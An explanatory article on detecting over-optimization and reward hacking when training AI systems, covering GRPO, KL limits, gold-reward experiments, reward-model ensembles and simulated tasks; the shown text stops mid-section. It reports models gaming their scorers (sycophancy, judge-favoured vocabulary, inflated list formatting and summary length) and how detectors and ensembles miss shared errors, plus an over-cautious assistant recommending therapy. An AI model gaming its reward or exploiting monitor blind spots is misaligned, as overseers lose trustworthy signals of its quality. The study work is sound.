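# Detecting over-optimization when the true objective cannot be specified exactly

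## What over-optimization is, and why the training score cannot reveal it

Over-optimization occurs when developers train an AI system to raise a score for too long. They use a score because they can rarely write down or measure exactly what they want from the system. At first, the score and the real result tend to improve together, but past some point the score keeps rising while the real result stalls or gets worse.

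The true objective is what the developers want, and the proxy reward is the measurable score that stands in for it during training. Over-optimization is a case of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once people start steering by it. In experiments with a simulated true objective, researchers have traced how performance on that objective rises and then falls. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) points to a case from a real product, the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users to an extreme degree.

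### How training raises a score

Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it try outputs or actions and scoring the results. Researchers call the model being trained the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to each possible output or action. A chat model's output is an answer, while a software agent's may be a long sequence of actions. A rollout is one output or sequence that the policy produces during training.

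Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, set out the steps of a widely used algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scorer gives each one a number. The algorithm then works out how far each answer stands above or below its group:

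advantage = (score − group mean) / group standard deviation

Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 get advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Every word in an answer gets the same advantage. If the top answer scored highest because of a flattering opening line, the flattery becomes more probable, just as a better argument would, because the formula does not distinguish between them. Training repeats this over many prompts, and developers periodically save copies of the model, called checkpoints, so they can return to an earlier state.

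The scorer takes several forms. A reward model is trained on choices that people or AI systems made between two answers, and learns to predict those choices. An LLM judge is a language model prompted to grade answers, often against a rubric, which is a weighted list of criteria. For mathematics and code, the scorer may be an automatic checker, such as a set of software tests. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues that all of these lose information. Very different behaviours can get the same score, so a valid proof and a fabricated one may earn equal reward.

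### Telling it apart from its neighbours

*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) defines over-optimization as a regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. A slightly wider definition counts all training after a higher proxy reward stops improving the result on the true objective, so it also includes the plateau before any decline.

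Over-optimization differs from overfitting. An overfitted model has memorized its training examples and does worse on new examples of the same task. Lambert explains that an over-optimized model has become better at earning the score, but the score has stopped tracking the goal. The usual check for overfitting, which is to measure performance on held-out prompts, will not detect over-optimization if performance is still measured by the proxy reward.

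Reward hacking is behaviour that earns proxy reward through a flaw in the proxy instead of doing the task as intended. Many authors use the term interchangeably with over-optimization, and hacking often causes the decline in quality, but either can occur alone. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) describes a production system in which an automatic edit to a prompt raised the pass rate on one of an LLM judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%. The edit had only introduced vocabulary that the judge favoured. Precision at finding defects, the actual task, did not change, so this was hacking without a loss of quality. Conversely, Lambert notes that too much training on preferences can leave a model verbose or rigid even where nobody can measure any hacking.

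A proxy can also be wrong from the start, so that the true result never improves and there is no turning point to find. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw et al., 2024) excludes that case from its definition of reward hacking. In the formal version, as restated in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), the proxy must correlate with the true reward under the starting policy, and hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy reward does worse on the true reward than the starting policy did. This baseline is lenient. If true quality starts at 0.5, peaks at 0.8 and settles at 0.6, the run has lost a quarter of its best quality, but it doesn't meet the definition because it still ends above its start.

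Some errors in a proxy do no harm. A judge that adds 0.3 to every answer's score misstates every score but, as Wahi points out, still ranks the answers correctly. GRPO subtracts the group mean, which removes the 0.3. The dangerous errors are those that vary from answer to answer, because training can favour the answers with the largest error.

### Two runs with the same score

Suppose an LLM judge's score equals the real quality of an answer plus a bonus whenever a certain phrase appears. In run A, the policy learns to write better answers. In run B, it learns to use the phrase, and its answers get worse. The score can rise by the same amount in both runs, so it cannot show which one is over-optimized.

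| | Quality, start to end | Phrase bonus, start to end | Judge's score, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.5 to 0.6 | 0 to 0 | 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Run B | 0.5 to 0.4 | 0 to 0.2 | 0.5 to 0.6 |

If the changes build up evenly, the two score curves coincide at every step, and both show a healthy rise. The slope, the smoothness and any forecast are computed from the same numbers, so they are also the same for both runs. Any test based on the curve therefore gives the same result in both cases, which is either a false alarm on run A or a failure to detect the damage in run B. A randomized test does not avoid this, because it has the same chance of raising an alarm in each run. Looking at the scores of single rollouts instead of the average does not help either, because one can construct the runs so that each rollout in A has a counterpart in B with the same score.

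In real runs, an exploit may well cause a visible change in the score curve, such as a sudden jump. But a developer who finds the jump suspicious is relying on a belief, drawn from something other than the score, about what real improvement looks like.

### Why a better score is not a way out

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) studies when a proxy reward can be designed so that increasing it never lowers the true reward. The paper calls a pair of rewards hackable if there are two policies such that moving from one to the other raises the proxy reward and lowers the true one. If no such policies exist, the proxy is unhackable.

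Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because cleaning just the attic earns more proxy reward than cleaning just the other two rooms, even though the owner would prefer the other two. A proxy that gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no change in which rooms the robot cleans raises the proxy reward while lowering the value to the owner.

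The good proxy is safe only if the robot chooses its rooms deterministically. If the robot acts at random, as a language model does when it samples an answer, the good proxy also fails. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise cleans nothing scores 0.5 on average on the proxy and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while a robot that always cleans the kitchen scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1.

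Skalse and colleagues prove that this holds in general. If every policy is allowed, including those that act at random, a proxy is hackable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or one of the two rewards is the same for all policies. A constant reward provides no training signal. A proxy that ranks all policies correctly would be equivalent to the true objective, which the developers could not write down. The problem remains even if we consider only policies that already score well on the proxy.

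As an exception, some useful unhackable proxy exists for any finite list of policies, but this helps little when training can shift a model's probabilities by tiny amounts in any direction. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition missing from the original theorem but keeps the conclusion.

A single pair of policies ranked in the wrong order is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never come near either of them. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking. But their theorem does mean that developers cannot trust a rising score merely because they designed the proxy with care.

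### Where outside information comes from

Any detector therefore needs information from outside the proxy reward. The most direct way to get it is to occasionally pay experts, or run slower and stronger judges, to evaluate a sample of rollouts. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used a panel of three leading models for this, required all three to agree on each criterion, and kept the panel out of training. At the end of the two-run example, the runs differ in true quality by 0.2. If a single judgment is typically off by 0.3, the average of 36 independent judgments is off by about 0.05, which is accurate enough to tell the runs apart. Averaging does not remove errors that all the judgments share.

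Checking the policy against a second proxy takes less work. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a set of human preferences in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one model and tracked its score on the other. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on the first model stopped carrying over to the second. This check works when the two proxies have different flaws. If both overrated the same phrase, both would give run B a high score.

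Developers can also compare the policy with an earlier one that they trust, usually the model before reinforcement learning. They know roughly how that model behaves, but the further the new policy moves from it, the less that knowledge applies.

Another option is to assume a limit on the proxy's error. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) use such a limit to stop training as soon as continuing could do harm under at least one true objective that the limit allows. This protects the developer only if the assumed limit is correct. A developer who believed that the phrase bonus could never exceed 0.05 would conclude from a rise of 0.1 in the score that quality had risen by at least 0.05. That conclusion would be correct for run A but badly wrong for run B.

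Finally, we have expectations about normal output, such as its length, its vocabulary and the number of steps an agent takes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports training runs in which the number of turns per task became erratic about fifteen training steps before the reward fell, and recommends an alarm at roughly one and a half times the usual number. Those runs collapsed, but in over-optimization the reward may never fall, which makes this kind of signal more valuable but also harder to check. New and better behaviour can also look abnormal.

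### Measuring distance with KL divergence

The standard measure of how far a policy has moved is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For a new policy P and a starting policy Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = sum over outputs x of P(x) × ln(P(x) / Q(x))

and its unit, with natural logarithms, is the nat. Take a model that can answer only "yes" or "no". The starting policy gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and after training "yes" has 0.9 and "no" has 0.1. The divergence is 0.9 × ln(1.8) + 0.1 × ln(0.2), or about 0.37 nats. Identical policies have a divergence of zero. The order of the two policies matters: swapping P and Q in this example gives 0.51.

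Computing the KL divergence exactly would require summing over every possible answer, which is infeasible for a real language model. Lambert describes the usual shortcut, which is to sample answers from the new policy and average the difference between the log probabilities that the new policy and the starting model give them. Most training of this kind also subtracts a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy near its starting point.

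KL divergence measures how far training has moved the model, but not whether the change was an improvement. If training had moved the model to 0.1 for "yes" and 0.9 for "no", the divergence would again be 0.37 nats, though one of the two models is presumably much better than the other. Wang and colleagues add that a policy can learn an exploit, such as a sycophantic tone, with very little increase in KL divergence, so a low value does not rule out over-optimization.

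How much divergence is too much depends on the proxy's quality. Aouad and colleagues analyse a simplified model in which a proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers, and a fraction p of all answers is relevant to any given prompt. They prove an upper bound on the gain in true reward. The bound rises with the KL divergence until the divergence reaches ln(1 + 2pM), then stops rising. With 100,000 comparisons and p at 0.01, this threshold is about 7.6 nats. Ten times as many comparisons would raise it by only about 2.3 nats.

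### How to score a detector

To evaluate a detector, researchers need to know when over-optimization or reward hacking began. They identify this training step, called the onset, by a stated rule. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for example, uses the earliest step at which two signals both pass their thresholds: the gap between the proxy reward and a clean reward, and the frequency of the shortcut behaviour. A different rule could give a different onset and so change how well the detector appears to perform.

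A miss is a bad checkpoint or run that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm on a good one. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a monitor of a different training failure, in which narrow training makes a model broadly harmful. Of 468 checkpoints, 217 were dangerous, and the monitor missed 1.8% of these, about 4. It raised false alarms on 2.0% of the rest, about 5. When bad checkpoints are rare, false alarms can outnumber true ones even at these low rates. Among 1,000 checkpoints with only 10 bad ones, the same monitor would raise about 20 false alarms and 10 true ones.

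Lead time is the number of training steps between a warning and the loss of quality it warns of, and it is negative when the warning comes late. *When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) deliberately spoiled the training of a small language model in several ways while tracking a statistic of its internal activity. The detector caught every failure within 60 steps, but its lead time ranged from 10 steps to −50. It also raised false alarms on healthy runs, because they differed from one another by more than each normally fluctuated.

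A detector usually produces a number, and someone has to choose the threshold for an alarm. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures performance without fixing a threshold. *A simulation-based evaluation of machine learning models for clinical decision support* defines it for patients who do or do not return to hospital, and the same definition applies here. AUROC is the share of all pairs of one bad and one good case in which the bad case gets the higher number. If two bad checkpoints get 0.9 and 0.4, and three good ones get 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the bad checkpoint scores higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Perfect separation gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5. A detector that uses only the judge's score gives runs A and B the same number, so its AUROC on such pairs is exactly 0.5, with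 ties counted as half.

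## Experiments with a simulated true objective: distance and disagreement as warnings

To trace how the true objective rises and then falls during over-optimization, researchers need to measure it at every stage. A team at OpenAI first paid people to provide that measurement, and later work used a large reward model instead. These experiments produced two candidate warning signals: the policy's distance from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, and the disagreement between several reward models about the same outputs.

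### People rate increasingly optimized summaries

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained language models to summarize Reddit posts. Labellers picked the better of two summaries, and the researchers trained a reward model on these choices and then a policy against the reward model. The reward included the usual KL penalty for moving away from the starting model. By varying the size of this penalty, the researchers produced policies ranging from lightly to heavily optimized against one early version of the reward model. Labellers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones.

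Light optimization improved the summaries. With further optimization, labellers liked the summaries less and less, although the reward model predicted that they would like them more. Eventually, the model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labellers' choices.

The same thing happened with ROUGE, a formula that scores a summary by its overlap with a human-written one, except that quality peaked sooner and at a lower level. ROUGE also became less informative as the models improved. It agreed with labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models trained only to imitate human examples. On summaries from the models trained with human feedback, agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance. If a developer had validated ROUGE before training, that result would no longer have held afterwards.

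Human ratings are the most direct signal in this field, but they are slow and noisy. The training comparisons alone took thousands of hours of labelling. Even the researchers agreed with one another on only 73% of comparisons, so finding where ratings peak takes many judgments at each level of optimization.

### A gold reward model in place of people

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* by simulating the true objective. In its place they used the score from a reward model with 6 billion parameters. They called this score the gold reward, and training never used it directly. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The researchers trained proxy reward models on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for testing. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion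 parameters, and the policy in the main experiments had 1.2 billion.

They then optimized against each proxy in two ways, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers to a prompt, and the one with the highest proxy reward is the output. Best-of-n doesn't change the model's weights, but a larger n means more optimization because it makes high-scoring answers more probable.

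That shift in probability has a KL divergence, which follows from n alone. Rank all possible answers from 0 to 1 by proxy reward. A random answer is equally likely to have any rank u, while the best of n has probability density n × u^(n−1). Averaging the logarithm of that density over the winning answers gives

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

which is 1.4 nats for n = 10 and 5.9 nats for n = 1,000.

Gao and colleagues expressed their results in terms of d, the square root of the KL divergence. They set the starting policy's gold reward R to zero and fitted one law to each method:

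- best-of-n sampling: R = d(α − βd)
- reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

Here α describes how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β describes how fast the gain erodes. The researchers chose the best-of-n law using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats. The law for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

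Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they withstood more optimization. More preference data helped too, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance.

Random noise in the proxy would not produce such a peak. Suppose the proxy reward equals true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise. Selecting answers with a high proxy reward then yields a fixed share of the promised gain:

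true gain = proxy gain × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the two variances are equal, a proxy gain of 2 brings a true gain of 1. The true result rises more slowly than the proxy but never falls. A widening gap between the proxy reward and an outside score is therefore weaker evidence of over-optimization than a fall in the outside score.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length has stopped helping. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025) addressed this mismatch by periodically retraining the reward model on the old comparisons, giving more weight to answers that the current policy was likely to write.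 This improved the final policy on summarization and chat tasks without new labels, which supports Gao and colleagues' explanation.

### Using the laws to choose a stopping point

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β), or a KL divergence of α²/(4β²). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β − β ln d, so the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

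A stopping rule based on these formulas would be simple but very sensitive to β. The table shows this for best-of-n with α = 1 and three illustrative values of β.

| β | d at peak | KL at peak (nats) | n at peak | Gold reward at peak | Gold reward at n = 1,400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 4.00 | about 150 | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| 0.40 | 1.25 | 1.56 | about 12 | 0.63 | 0 |

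Raising β from 0.20 to 0.25 reduces the best n by a factor of almost ten. The curve is fairly flat near its peak, so a developer who assumes a β of 0.20 when the real value is 0.25 loses only 6% of the available gain. But if the real value is 0.40, the developer loses the whole gain.

In reinforcement learning, the location of the peak depends exponentially on α/β. With α = 1, changing β from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from about 20 nats to 7.4. Stopping at 20 nats when β is 0.5 would lose about 18% of the maximum gain.

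Gao and colleagues could estimate α and β because they had the gold reward. A developer without one could buy human ratings at a few levels of optimization, but the ratings would have to be accurate. Dividing the best-of-n law by d gives the straight line R/d = α − βd, so two measurements determine both coefficients. Suppose the true gains are 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2. Then α = 1 and β = 0.2, and the peak is at n = 1,400. If the raters put the second gain at 1.1, the estimates become α = 1.05 and β = 0.25, and the peak appears to be at n = 220.

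The proxy's accuracy on held-out comparisons is much easier to measure, but it is a poor substitute. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, trained ten reward models on data with different shares of the labels flipped, then used each in turn as the gold model for the other nine. More accurate proxies tended to produce better policies, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But proxies of similar accuracy led to considerably different amounts of over-optimization, so a developer can't decide when to stop from accuracy alone.

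The amount of preference data gives a rough guide to how far a proxy can be optimized. Aouad and colleagues derived an upper bound on the true gain that stops rising at a certain KL divergence, and tested their theory with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and tried best-of-n up to n = 8,192. The highest gold reward grew roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. But to turn their threshold into a KL limit, a developer would need to know what fraction of all answers is relevant to a given prompt. The theory uses this fraction as a stylized measure of how well preference data carries over between prompts. The researchers themselves used the gold reward to locate each peak.

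### Why a KL limit does not carry over

A limit on KL divergence that works for one optimization method may be wrong for another. Gao and colleagues found that gold reward peaked and then fell at a much larger KL divergence in reinforcement learning than in best-of-n, so a limit tuned on best-of-n would stop reinforcement learning much too early. The divergence grows only with the logarithm of n in best-of-n, but it grew roughly with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, where each update starts from the previous policy. The two methods looked more alike in a plot of gold reward against proxy reward, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

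A policy can also use up a KL limit without changing the quality of its answers. Suppose an answer has ten places where the starting model chooses between two equally good synonyms with equal probability. A new policy that always uses the first synonym gives equally good answers, but its KL divergence from the starting model is 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9 nats, which is more than best-of-1,400 sampling produces.

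The KL penalty doesn't solve the problem either. Gao and colleagues ran reinforcement learning with several penalty sizes and found that the gold reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. A larger penalty made the run settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. At a given distance, it also raised the proxy reward without measurably raising the gold reward, which widened the gap between the two. They warn that this finding may depend on their training settings. If it holds, choosing a penalty is the same problem as choosing a stopping point and needs the same missing calibration.

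Recent work makes a universal limit look even less plausible. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories, using LLM judges' comparisons of paired outputs. Their gold model was a 32-billion-parameter model trained on votes on Reddit stories. They tried five strengths of a constraint that keeps the policy close to its starting model. The weakest constraint gave the highest peak gold score, 1,122 on the Elo scale, which rates competitors by their wins and losses. The strongest peaked at 357, so a cautious developer who chose it would have missed most of the improvement. The experiment did not identify any safe level of divergence.

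Policy size can also affect when the gold reward peaks. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that the gold reward peaked at nearly the same KL divergence for both. Raychev and colleagues measured training steps instead, and found that with a judge that reasons before its verdict, a policy with 4 billion parameters peaked at around step 320 and one with 8 billion at around step 130. These results don't strictly conflict, because KL divergence and training steps are different measures. But a developer who applied the smaller policy's step limit to the larger one would have overshot the peak by almost 200 steps.

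*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) also reports that the true reward rises and then falls as best-of-n optimization increases on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, so the pattern is not limited to matters of taste. It isn't universal, though. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) lists three other possible shapes for the true reward as optimization increases: a steady rise, an immediate decline, and an initial decline followed by improvement. In the last case, a developer who stopped at the first decline would miss the later improvement.

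### When the gold reward is itself a proxy

These simulations measure the gap between a proxy and a gold model, but not the gap between the gold model and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this omission as the main limitation of their work.

In Raychev and colleagues' story-writing experiment, 94% of the stories they examined from a policy at its peak gold rating began with the same line. A person reading a few dozen of these stories would notice the repetition at once, but the gold model still rated the policy highly.

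One of the main findings was that the gold model usually rated policies higher when they were trained by judges that state only a verdict than by judges that reason first. The researchers checked this with a separate 235-billion-parameter model, which compared stories from both kinds of policy and preferred those from the verdict-only kind in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. A rise in gold reward is therefore good evidence that a policy better matches the gold model's preferences, but weaker evidence that quality has improved.

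### Errors that almost no distance can reveal

A KL limit relies on the idea that a policy close to its starting point can't exploit the proxy very much. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that this can fail badly if the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are rare, but less rare than in any distribution whose tail shrinks exponentially. If the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the starting policy, there are policies with both an arbitrarily high average proxy reward and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy.

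The proof works by making extreme scores slightly more common. Suppose that under the starting policy a fraction 1/t² of answers scores above t, so one answer in 100 million scores above 10,000. A new policy produces such answers one time in 1,000 and otherwise behaves as before. Its average proxy reward rises by more than 10, but its KL divergence from the starting policy is only about 0.01 nats. If the tail were light, with a fraction e^(−t) of answers scoring above t, the same change would produce a divergence of about 10 nats.

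Average true quality barely changes because 999 answers in 1,000 are as good as before, provided that true quality is not itself heavy-tailed. The proxy reward rises sharply without a matching gain in quality, and the KL divergence stays too small to trigger an alarm. The theorem shows only that such policies exist, and Kwa and colleagues note that ordinary training may well not find them. A bounded score, such as a judge's grade from 0 to 1, rules out this extreme case.

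They also prove that if true quality has no upper limit, and errors are light-tailed and independent of it, then relaxing the KL penalty raises true quality without limit.

To see which case applies in practice, the researchers scored 30,000 random strings of text and 16,000 chat model outputs with two open reward models. Most of the score distributions looked light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high reward. A policy that produced the best text they found 1% of the time would have moved by about 13 nats and gained only about 0.02 in reward, which is far from the catastrophic case.

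This is puzzling, because Gao and colleagues observed over-optimization in reward models of much the same kind. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that errors are not independent of quality, and they give an example. Suppose a proxy makes large random errors on answers of middling quality and none on very good or very bad ones. It is right on average at every level of quality, so a developer who checked it for bias would find none. Yet the highest scores go almost entirely to middling answers with large positive errors, because errors large enough to produce those scores are more common than answers good enough to earn them. As selection becomes stricter, the average true quality of the selected answers falls back to its level without selection.

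### A second reward model as a check

Distance measures how far a policy has moved from familiar behavior, and disagreement between reward models is meant to indicate whether their scores can still be trusted at that distance.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) reports the simplest version of the experiment, in which two reward models each learned from half of the preference data. Their scores diverged at all seven model sizes tested, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. Larger reward models were more robust.

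Splitting the data lowers the upper bound on the gain only slightly in the simplified model of Aouad and colleagues. When 1% of answers are relevant to each prompt, going from 100,000 comparisons to 50,000 lowers the bound by about 5%.

The training score gave no such warning. It rose roughly linearly with the square root of the KL divergence, and Gao and colleagues later found that their proxy scores rose in much the same way while the gold reward was falling.

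Bai and colleagues found another useful signal by comparing the policy's scores with the range of scores in the reward model's training data. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, the policy scored near the top of that range, where the training data had few examples. On ordinary requests for help, it scored well within the range. Averaging over both kinds of prompt would have hidden this difference. They concluded that they had over-optimized harmlessness and were probably still under-optimizing helpfulness. Earlier policies had shown clear signs of over-optimized harmlessness, such as recommending therapy to users who expressed any distress.

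### Ensembles of reward models

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, worked with five reward models instead of two. All five learned from the same data and differed only in the random numbers that set their initial scoring layer and the order of the examples. The researchers compared three ways to combine the five scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score
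- the mean minus λ times the variance, where λ sets the weight on disagreement

The last two are conservative, since an answer that only one member scores too highly gains little from that error. Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. With best-of-n, neither conservative method showed any over-optimization up to n = 12,500, while the mean did when the labels were noisy. With reinforcement learning, both conservative methods reduced over-optimization, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

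So disagreement is informative, and in these experiments using it made the exact KL setting matter less. But Coste and colleagues used it to change the reward rather than as an alarm. To use it as an alarm, someone would still have to choose the level of disagreement at which to stop.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested ensembles on preferences from real people and reached a less optimistic conclusion. For each task and model size they trained 25 reward models, by pretraining five language models from scratch and fine-tuning each one five times. The 25 were almost equally accurate on held-out data, but during reinforcement learning their rankings of the policy's outputs agreed less and less, especially when the KL penalty was small. Disagreement has to grow in this way to be useful as a warning. Agreement was lower still between reward models from different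 pretraining runs, so an ensemble built from one pretrained model, like that of Coste and colleagues, is likely to understate the uncertainty.

Two reward models can agree about a set of answers and still give them very different raw scores. A reward model trained on comparisons learns only differences between answers to the same prompt, so adding a constant to all its scores for a prompt doesn't affect how well it fits the comparisons. For example, one model might score two answers 1 and 2, and another might score them 6 and 7. Eisenstein and colleagues corrected for this by adding a training term that pulls scores towards zero. Without such a correction, or a comparison of rankings instead of scores, these constants could set off an alarm based on disagreement.

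### Shared errors produce no disagreement

The more serious problem is that ensemble members can be wrong together. Each reward model's score is the sum of true quality, an error that all members share, and an error of its own. Subtracting one member's score from another's cancels the true quality and the shared error, leaving only the individual errors. The table gives an illustrative case with three reward models.

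| Answer | True quality | Three scores | Mean | Lowest | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound answer | 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Poor answer that fools one model | 0.3 | 0.9, 0.3, 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| Poor answer that fools all three | 0.3 | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |

The variance reveals the answer that one model overrates, and taking the lowest score puts it below the sound answer. Neither method helps with the answer that all three models overrate. It scores highest under every rule and the models don't disagree about it, so training will favour it. Adding more reward models with the same flaw would only make the ensemble look more certain.

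Eisenstein and colleagues found five such errors in their trained policies. In a task that rewarded helpful answers, about 8% of the answers in the preference data were formatted as lists, compared with roughly 50% of the policy's answers after training against the ensemble. When the reward was based on human preferences between summaries, the policy's summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the original. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains less that could be wrong. In each case, the individual members pushed the policy in the same direction as the ensemble.

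The researchers suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for answers near the borderline between good and bad, but underestimate it for answers far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. If the preference data slightly favours longer summaries, for example, every member can learn that longer is better, with no examples of overlong summaries to correct it. Disagreement is therefore least reliable for the kind of answers a heavily optimized policy is likely to produce.

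Later researchers have mostly tried to make ensembles need less computation or make their members more varied. *UMM-RM* (2025) surveys designs in which several small scoring layers share one large model, and others in which each member has its own small set of added weights. The second kind resisted reward hacking better. But varying the weights does not remove a bias that all members learn from the same preference data.

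The same caution applies to whatever scores the final result. Eisenstein and colleagues evaluated their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same preference data, and also with PaLM 2, a general language model not trained on those data. The PaLM 2 evaluation showed more reward hacking, because PaLM 2 favored the trained policies less as their KL divergence grew. The larger reward model had overrated the policies, probably because it shared some of the smaller models' errors. For a developer, an additional evaluator's origin therefore matters more than the number of evaluators. Researchers later applied the same reasoning when they used panels of stronger judges to check rubric-graded answers.

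## Simulated traffic, epidemics and grid worlds

In a simulated road network or epidemic, researchers can write the true objective as an exact formula, whereas a gold reward model only approximates what people want. They can then hide the formula from training and test a detector against it. Two studies used such simulations to find out what developers can do without the true reward. One compared the trained policy with a policy that people already trust. The other derived a rule for stopping training before the true reward can fall, which requires the developer to know roughly how wrong the proxy is.

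### Sudden changes in behaviour

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) built nine flawed proxy rewards for four simulated tasks: controlling traffic, responding to COVID-19, dosing insulin and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained policies of very different sizes on each proxy and measured the true reward each policy earned.

In one traffic task, cars join a highway from an on-ramp. The policy controls a few self-driving cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The true objective is short commutes with little acceleration, but the proxy replaces commute time with average speed. Small policies merged their cars, which slightly slowed the highway traffic. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp and never merged.

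Suppose there are 18 cars on the highway and 2 on the ramp. If merging makes every car drive at 20 metres per second, the average speed is 20. If the 2 cars sit still on the ramp and the others drive at 25, the average is 22.5, so the proxy reward is higher even though two cars never arrive.

In the COVID task, the policy raises, lowers or keeps the level of social-distancing rules each day, on a five-stage scale. It receives test results but not the true number of infections. The true reward combines public health, the economy and political cost, and the proxy leaves out political cost. Larger policies imposed restrictions much earlier, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restriction low. But people faced strict rules with few visible signs of an epidemic, which Pan and colleagues expect to cause unrest.

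Five of the nine proxies led to a fall in true reward, and for four of them the fall came abruptly once policies passed a certain size. A developer extrapolating from smaller policies would have had little warning. Checking the correlation between proxy and true reward would not have helped much either, because in most cases it stayed clearly positive across 30 rollouts, even for policies that were hacking the proxy.

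These experiments mostly compare separate policies of different sizes, so they don't show how much lead time a monitor would have within one training run. The Riverraid experiments did vary the length of training, and the true reward first rose with the proxy reward and then fell.

### Comparing an unknown policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues built a benchmark for this problem called Polynomaly. A detector gets a trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable but not excellent, and an unknown policy. It has to label the unknown policy acceptable or problematic without access to the true reward.

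The trusted policies were small or medium-sized networks, because these earned a reasonable true reward without hacking. The benchmark contains 74 unknown policies across five tasks. One author labelled the policies by comparing their true rewards, and the benchmark leaves out those with ambiguous labels. Omitting them makes the task easier than in practice, where a detector must also classify borderline policies.

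The detectors let the unknown policy act and pause at regular intervals, every step in the COVID task and every tenth step in traffic. At each pause, they compare the probabilities that the two policies would give to each action in the current situation. Pan and colleagues tried two measures of distance between these distributions, P and Q. The Jensen–Shannon divergence compares each with their average, M:

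JSD = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

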